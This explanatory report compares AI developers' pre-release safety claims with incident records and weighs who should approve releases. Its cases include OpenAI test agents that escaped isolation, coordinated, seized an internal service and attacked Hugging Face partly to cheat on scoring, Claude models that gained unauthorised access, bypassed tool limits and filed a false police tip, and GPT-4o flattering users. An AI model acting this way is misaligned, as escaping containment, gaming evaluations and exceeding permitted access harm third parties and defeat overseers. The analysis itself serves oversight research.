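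Comparing developers' pre-release statements with incident records can be seriously misleading if the researcher starts from the incidents. If 100 companies each correctly estimate a 5% chance of a bad accident this year, about five of them will have one. A researcher who studies only those five will find that they all thought an accident unlikely, and may wrongly conclude that the industry is overconfident. To measure how common overconfidence is, a researcher would have to collect the statements first and then follow all the companies, including the 95 or so that had no accident.

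The cases below mostly went wrong, and they're here because they did. They can show what kinds of misjudgment occur, but not how often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, each meant to work alone without open access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of their tasks were impossible, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

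OpenAI had given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how reliable ChatGPT is for customers, but much better evidence of how well OpenAI judged its ability to contain a model before release.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give this sequence:

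| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The security leaders who responded in July didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing |
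| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knew |
| July 19 to 21 | Another alert led staff to the attack | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

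Whether this was a mistaken belief depends on which people at OpenAI one means. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet, and a team there did know something of the kind. In June, on-call staff traced the activity to a test and decided to let it run, accepting the risk because they badly underestimated it. The leaders who handled the July outage apparently didn't understand that agents were communicating, so they misjudged what they were dealing with when testing resumed.

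Before May, OpenAI seems to have mostly assumed that the isolation worked, without testing it. Its technical report says the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". That understanding was out of date because the agents were better at finding security flaws, and at working together, than the controls allowed for. OpenAI overrated its containment partly because it underestimated what its models could do. Forecasters similarly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but here the error made the developer too confident.

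The number of agents also made a small risk large. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Suppose each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. An engineer who tried the environment with 100 agents would have a 99% chance of seeing none get out, and might well conclude that the environment was secure. With 30,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. The actual agents weren't independent, because one that found a way out could tell the others.

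California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

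If Bonta can prove that, the case will be strong evidence of misleading statements but much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a company that knows its safeguards are inadequate isn't overrating them. If OpenAI's leaders believed the assurances, they were overconfident but not lying. Some people at the company could have known the safeguards were inadequate while others believed the assurances. No court has ruled on any of this. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

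It is also easier to call the attack "entirely foreseeable" after it has happened. One of the outside investigators, an expert in AI risk with no product to sell, hadn't expected it either, and wrote an article titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that called the affair "an absolutely wild incident". But California doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack. It would be enough to show that OpenAI's staff could have predicted that agents might get past the controls again, since they had already seen this happen by the end of June.

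METR's investigation doesn't settle what OpenAI's staff believed. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13, and the company's response was outside their scope. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This is a reason to have some investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

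According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A database built from public reports would therefore miss more than 50 of them. Even with the full count, readers can't calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many test runs it came from or exactly what OpenAI counted as losing control.

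### Anthropic's tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. Anthropic's staff thought the environments had no internet connection, and the models' instructions said so too, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

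Nobody had tested this assumption, though it would probably have been easy to do so. An engineer could have tried to load a public website from inside the environment before starting. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed the one from January because it relied on another wrong assumption, about which tests could have reached the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned about evidence in a biased way and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company says it had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Anthropic therefore knew that its models might behave this way, and it accepted the risk because it wrongly assumed that their surroundings would prevent damage.

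The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also misjudged the danger of one of its tests. It deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise, as was its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests. It had no product to release and no stake in the model's reputation, so commercial optimism can't explain the misjudgment.

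These disclosures are unusual because they include the number of attempts, but the failure rate depends enormously on which attempts one counts:

| Search or test | Incidents or runs with unsanctioned actions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

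The last figure is the least informative. Anthropic included a very broad set of transcripts, and most of them probably came from tests that gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Including those tests lowers the rate. The UK figure comes from one model doing one exercise, with its usual security safeguards off. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. None of the three figures is a rate for ordinary customers.

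Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In these cases, models ran commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data and worked around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

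On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. When it landed on a page about the murder, it used a police form to claim it had seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and doing anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions apparently assumed the list covered everything that could go wrong on a random web page.

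The tip was marked as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They have a point, since a harmless outcome doesn't excuse taking so long to notice a false murder tip. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, which suggests that it no longer trusted its existing monitoring.

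Anthropic also made a prediction that can be compared with events. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The 2026 incidents don't contradict this, because they weren't catastrophes and involved later models.

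A developer's claim that the risk of a disaster is "very low" is hard to contradict. It might mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000, and one year without a disaster is very weak evidence for either over the other. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, a year without the disaster favours the first by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.99/0.80), while a disaster favours the second by a factor of 20. So a company can make overconfident statements about rare disasters for years before the record counts clearly against it. Predictions about smaller and more frequent failures, such as how many test runs in a thousand will include an unsanctioned action, would be much quicker to check.

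### Driverless cars

Driverless car companies have missed many of their launch dates, but their safety claims are easier to check than those of AI labs because the companies must report crashes and some publish their mileage.

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *The Cult of AI*, a guide to AI failures from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that Uber had programmed the car to recognise pedestrians crossing in or near a crosswalk, but not jaywalkers. Uber hadn't tested its assumption about where people cross, which any Tempe resident could have corrected. The human safety driver, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, had been looking at a phone.

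In the summer of 2023, Cruise, the General Motors driverless-car company, ran full-page newspaper advertisements saying that humans are terrible drivers. It said that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had been the main cause of 92% fewer collisions than human drivers would have been. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

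The 92% figure may have been roughly right, since one crash doesn't refute a claim about average collision rates. But most collisions are minor, so the figure was weak evidence about serious ones. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a terrible driver could easily go a million miles without one. The assumption that pulling over after a crash is safe also failed in a situation that Cruise evidently hadn't tested well enough.

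Cruise then left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. This is the only case here in which a company has admitted to such a misleading statement. The crash reports are a better record than a collection of news stories, but the regulator still gets its first account of a crash from the company that built the car.

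Waymo's claims have proved much more accurate. In December 2023 it reported that, over 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. As a prediction about later driving, that was slightly optimistic, since the reduction was about 80% over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. However, Waymo had also changed how it calculated the human rate.

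Waymo's own staff did those calculations, but outsiders have examined parts of the record. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with the number expected from human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to generate 26 bodily injury claims over that distance, and Waymo's cars generated two. If Waymo's cars were no safer than people, the chance of two claims or fewer would be about two in a billion. The study wasn't fully independent, because some of its co-authors were Waymo employees. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had no such connection, read Waymo's reports of its most serious crashes and found that other drivers had caused most of them.

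Waymo was broadly right about its cars' injury rate but wrong about whether it had fixed a particular fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The district, which had cameras on its buses, found further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall.

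### Recalled medical devices

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), examined the 950 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or about 6%, in 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

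Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (testing on data from real patients). Their makers usually hadn't broken any rule. Most AI devices reach the market through a route in which the manufacturer shows that its product is similar enough to one already on sale, which often doesn't require a study in patients. The makers of the devices that gave wrong readings probably assumed, without testing, that a program that worked in development would work in a clinic.

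The recalls alone don't prove that developers were overconfident. Some were for physical hazards that had nothing to do with AI, and validation on patients wouldn't have caught all the others. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to release products too early, but the companies' devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault. A manufacturer that watches its products closely will also recall more of them than one that ignores complaints.

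The recall notices don't include each manufacturer's stated error rate from before authorisation, the number of patients who then used the device or the number of wrong results, all of which would help in assessing the manufacturer's judgment. The record also leaves out much medical software. For example, Epic's 2018 sepsis model is not among the recalls, because Epic sold it without FDA authorisation. Hospitals found that the model's accuracy figures were too high for their own patients.

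## Whose judgment should decide a release?

Most software, including most AI, reaches customers without outside approval, as Epic's 2018 sepsis model did. A *release gate* is a point at which someone has the power to stop a release. At most AI companies, the company's own managers have that power.

Whose judgment should decide a release depends on two questions that are easily confused: how likely the system is to fail seriously, and how much risk is acceptable. Answering the first takes knowledge, but knowledge can't settle the second, because the people who would be harmed have a claim to a say, however little they know about AI. For a system that could do serious and lasting damage, the most defensible arrangement is for the developer to supply the evidence, people with no stake in the release to estimate the chance of failure, and a public body to set the limit. This process isn't worth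 the time for a cheap product that the developer can withdraw within hours.

### The break-even chance of failure

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of 10 million, whether or not it later fails, and that a serious failure would cost 1 billion. If the chance of failure is *p*, releasing the system is worthwhile on average when

*p* × 1,000 million < 10 million,

so the break-even chance is 1%. A developer who puts the chance at 0.5% expects an average loss of 5 million against a gain of 10 million, and will want to release. An independent evaluator who puts it at 2% expects a loss of 20 million and will want to hold. They agree completely about costs and benefits, so they are disagreeing only about a fact. Estimates of rare disasters are hard to check, though reference class forecasting would help if there were enough similar releases to learn from.

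A biased estimate does no damage unless it changes the decision. Suppose the developer always puts the chance of failure at a quarter of its true value:

| True chance of failure | Developer's estimate | Developer's decision | Average result of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | Release, rightly | Gain of 6 million |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | Release, rightly | Gain of 2 million |
| 2% | 0.5% | Release, wrongly | Loss of 10 million |
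| 3.6% | 0.9% | Release, wrongly | Loss of 26 million |
| 8% | 2% | Hold, rightly | Loss of 70 million |

The bias changes the decision only when the true chance of harm is between 1% and 4%. A developer who is four times too optimistic can still decide correctly about a nearly harmless product or an obviously dangerous one. Independent review is therefore most useful for borderline systems.

Pessimism costs less than optimism in this example. An evaluator who always puts the chance of failure at four times its true value will wrongly stop systems with a true chance between 0.25% and 1%, losing an average benefit of at most 7.5 million. The optimist can lose nearly 30 million. So when a failure would cost far more than a release would bring in, there is some reason to let cautious people decide on the release, even if they are no better calibrated than the developer.

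Even a perfectly calibrated developer could release a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit but would pay only 100 million of the billion, because it would go bankrupt or because courts couldn't trace most of the harm to its product. It would then break even at a 10% chance of harm. If it knew the true chance was 5%, it could release the system expecting to gain 5 million, even though the expected result for everyone together was a loss of 40 million. Making developers liable for all the harm would help, but only up to the amount they could pay.

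People may also reasonably want a different limit from the one that money implies. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They argued that dying people could sensibly accept risks that healthy people wouldn't. Their claim was mainly about whose risk it was, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. Patients who take the tablets listed in a discharge letter have the same kind of claim, and the hospital's purchasing manager can't make it for them. Unlike the activists, they might use it to ask for more caution.

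### Who could hold the gate?

| Possible gatekeeper | Knowledge | Incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training and past failures | Gains from a release, loses from a scandal | Hours to weeks | Its board, customers and the courts |
| Deployer | Its own staff, records and clients | Wants savings, pays for some failures | Weeks to months | Its clients, regulators and the courts |
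| Users in a live trial | How the system behaves in real work | Want something useful or pleasant | Days, for faults they notice | None beyond their own work |
| Independent evaluator | Many systems, but only what the developer reveals | Wants a good reputation and more work | Weeks | Whoever hired it |
| Regulator | Records from a whole industry, often with few specialists | Gets more blame for disasters than for delays | Months | Legislators and the courts |

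No option in the table does well on every criterion. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers and deployers of general-purpose AI can't find every critical flaw in their systems, particularly when people use a system in ways nobody considered during development. Users and outside researchers know other subjects and look for faults in other ways, which is a good reason to listen to them. But someone who finds a flaw isn't necessarily in a position to decide whether it is bad enough to stop a release.

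### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what different people thought of the update before launch, so the case is useful for comparing the judgment of the people who had a say in the release.

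The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' vague unease, and released the update.

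OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The best judgment before launch came from OpenAI's testers, who didn't make the release decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the "biggest miss" was trusting the automated tests and the live trial over the testers. Morton Thiokol's managers also overruled their engineers before the Challenger disaster. But OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. Those false alarms matter because a tester who is uneasy about every launch will eventually be right, but a company that always obeyed that tester would never release anything.

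Users' ratings in the live trial did not stop the faulty update, but users made the fault obvious within two days once the whole public had the model. A rating records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it suspects that this made the model more agreeable. Because the trial measured success with similar ratings, OpenAI was partly asking users to approve behavior that users' ratings had produced.

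OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so deployers, such as employers whose staff relied on ChatGPT, had no chance to test and judge it first.

Outside evaluators might have caught the sycophancy, since researchers had published tests for it by 2023. They would have needed a few days with the model and a reason to run those tests. A regulator would probably have been too slow. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and a 30-day review of each would have taken five months in total. The regulator might also have looked for the wrong thing, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

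OpenAI has since promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the live trial goes well. This rule is better, but the company still decides when to apply it.

### Requiring two approvals

A system could need two approvals before release, for example one from the developer's safety staff and one from an outside evaluator. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 10% of bad systems and wrongly stops 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both approvals would reduce the share of bad systems released from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). It would also raise the share of good systems wrongly stopped from 10% to 19%, because both judges would pass only 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9).

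Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on how many systems are bad and how much a failure costs. Suppose 100 systems out of 1,000 are bad. A single judge would release 10 of them and stop 90 good ones. Requiring two judges to approve would release 1 bad system and stop 171 good ones. The second approval therefore prevents nine bad releases but stops 81 more good ones. If each release is worth 10 million and each bad system causes a failure costing 1 billion, the second approval is well worth requiring. If a failure costs less than 100 million, it does more harm than good. In practice, the loss from stopping good systems is usually smaller, because a developer can fix a system or produce better evidence and apply again.

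The benefit shrinks quickly if the judges aren't independent. Suppose the second judge simply follows the first in some share of cases, perhaps because both rely on the developer's test results, and judges independently in the rest:

| Share of cases in which the second judge follows the first | Bad systems released | Good systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 19% |
| A quarter | 3.25% | 16.75% |
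| Half | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A second approval adds only half as much protection if the judges share evidence half the time, and none if they always share it.

Pay can do similar damage even when the judges share no evidence. An evaluator who wants the developer's business next year may become lenient and pass 40% of bad systems instead of 10%. The share of bad systems released then rises from 1% to 4%. The judges may also become less careful because each expects the other to catch bad systems. If each passes 30% of them, 9% are released, hardly fewer than the 10% that one careful judge would pass.

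A bad system is more likely to be released when only one of several judges has to approve it. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad system, a developer who can take a rejected system to a second judge will get 19% of its bad systems through. Competition between AI companies has much the same effect, because the most optimistic company can release a model that the others have judged too dangerous. If five companies could each release the same dangerous kind of model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

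### Drugs, cars and aircraft

American drug regulation separates the people who test a product from the people who decide on it. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials. FDA staff comment on the design of the main trials beforehand, review the data on individual patients afterwards, and decide whether the company may sell the drug. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, it also required them to show that the drugs worked.

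An outsider who knows less about a product than the company that makes it can still be an effective gatekeeper if the company has to show that the product is safe. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the company's safety data inadequate, despite its complaints about the delay. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and affected thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey didn't know this would happen, but she could make the company wait because it hadn't shown that the drug was safe.

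About four in ten drugs that enter the last stage of trials are never submitted for approval. A company can sensibly pay for a trial that it gives only a 60% chance of success, so this failure rate is not in itself evidence that drug companies overrate their products. The failures mostly show why patients need the trials.

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them. The road safety regulator buys some cars to test and can order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone sells it, usually after tests by an approved laboratory. American self-certification is faster and leaves the responsibility clearly with the manufacturer. Tesla began giving American customers its supervised self-driving software in 2020, and at the end of 2025 drivers in the EU still couldn't use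 it. Whether European drivers missed a benefit or avoided a danger depends on how safe the software is.

It is hard to tell which system produces safer cars. The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the EU, but Americans also drive further, in heavier vehicles and on different roads.

Advance approval can fail when the manufacturer knows the test. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The software fooled authorities in Europe and in the United States, where cars also need approval before sale for emissions, though not for safety. Engineers at West Virginia University, who had no power over Volkswagen, exposed the problem in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. European carmakers had also been able to choose which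 country's authority to apply to and which laboratory to pay, which gave the authorities and laboratories a reason to be lenient. The EU has since tightened its rules and now checks more cars after they go on sale.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting a developer's employees act as the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve parts on its behalf. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

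Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it didn't give the FAA the simulator result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf reported signs of undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

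Someone at the developer knew about the danger, but nobody who was both willing and able to stop the aircraft found out. Delegation doesn't always end this way. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became very safe.

The FAA also misjudged how much risk was acceptable. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate was alarming enough, but the agency accepted a risk that passengers knew nothing about and would surely have refused.

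### Who holds the gate for AI now?

The largest AI companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, and senior management can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the group's possible recommendations, which include going ahead, doing more testing and strengthening protections. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The process formally includes more than one approval, but the judges all belong to one organisation and presumably look at much the same test results, which puts them near the bottom of the table of shared evidence.

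Anthropic gives a larger role to people who hold no shares in the company. Under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic reports on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons include the claim that a model adds little to existing risks, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board. An independent reviewer must examine the report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report.

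According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust can also request an external review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the problem of pay, because the managers who want the release can no longer choose reviewers freely. However, a reviewer of a risk report still can't veto the model.

Competition weakens these promises. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had promised not to release anything above "medium risk". A reasonable argument for the change is that a second dangerous model may add little to the harm from the first. But if every company reasons this way, one company's overoptimism can lower the standard for all of them.

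The US government now tests some AI models but has not given itself the power to block their release. In May 2026, it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the agreements, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

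In June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

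Officials finished the detailed rules in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that they still hadn't published them. Fortune (2026) reported that the rules cover closed models (those others can't download) that have the most advanced abilities and pose national security risks. According to Fortune's source, the government hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". On September 29, the White House announced a further order and an agreement with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

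Government testers have no product to sell, and the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any AI company does. But the process covers only a narrow question and is secret. Customers can't learn from it whether a model gives reliable medical advice, and the public has no say in a limit it isn't allowed to see.

Some American states have gone further, though mostly by requiring paperwork. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), laws in California and New York generally make developers assess and disclose their own risks, while a new Illinois law requires independent verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2028, AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and very large models must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. Fines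 run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a company of that size could easily afford.

The audits check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says they confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", so a developer with a lax framework could pass. An honest auditor would still catch a company that promised a test and then skipped it, which is useful because many public assurances are hard to check.

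### The European Union's choice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a release gate, because developers of "high-risk" systems must show that they meet its requirements before selling them. For most uses on the Act's list, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for loans, the developer does the assessment itself. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the developer may do the assessment only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. AI in a product that already requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that assessment.

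This is a compromise between the American and European approaches to cars. The EU doesn't have enough qualified assessors to examine every recruitment program, and many of the programs are probably harmless. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software made a mistake, and without complaints, an optimistic self-assessment may go unnoticed. That makes self-assessment harder to defend for hiring software than for products whose failures are obvious.

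None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release them. A voluntary code of practice also asks them, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model after its release. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which matches the company's practices to the European code and California's law and includes a section on determining whether a systemic risk is acceptable. So OpenAI still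 makes the first decision about how much risk the public should bear, although regulators can now object.

### Can outsiders know enough?

Developers can fairly object that outsiders don't know their systems well enough to judge them. Reuel and colleagues point out, for example, that only the developer can report with authority on where a model's training data came from or what the model cost to build.

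Outsiders often can't run their own tests, either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator needs the freedom to judge and publish, the technical means to run and repeat tests, and the resources to keep going as new models appear. They examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computers and access to models had at most partial independence. In one 2025 exercise, staff at Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues judged independence from published documents, which may be incomplete.

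Adan and colleagues also discuss a subtler problem, in which researchers who depend on a company's goodwill avoid findings that might lose them access, even though nobody has threatened them. METR's investigators admitted a related worry in their report on OpenAI's runaway agents.

But disclosure rules could remedy much of outsiders' ignorance. The FAA would have known about the ten-second reaction if Boeing had been required to hand over every simulator result and had done so. A gatekeeper could require developers to submit all their test results, including failures, along with their staff's written doubts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators legal protection. The Illinois law forbids retaliation against employees who disclose violations and requires large developers to set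 up an anonymous way to report them. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release, so a gatekeeper who could hear from them in confidence might learn a lot.

### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator with full access may still be too friendly to the developer. Fees from drug companies pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although nearly all its outside advisers thought the evidence didn't show it worked. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

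There is good experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes them more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust. Independent checks put the true figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, it can't show how much the pay mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also much easier than estimating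 the risk from an AI model, but an AI regulator could adopt the same combination of changes.

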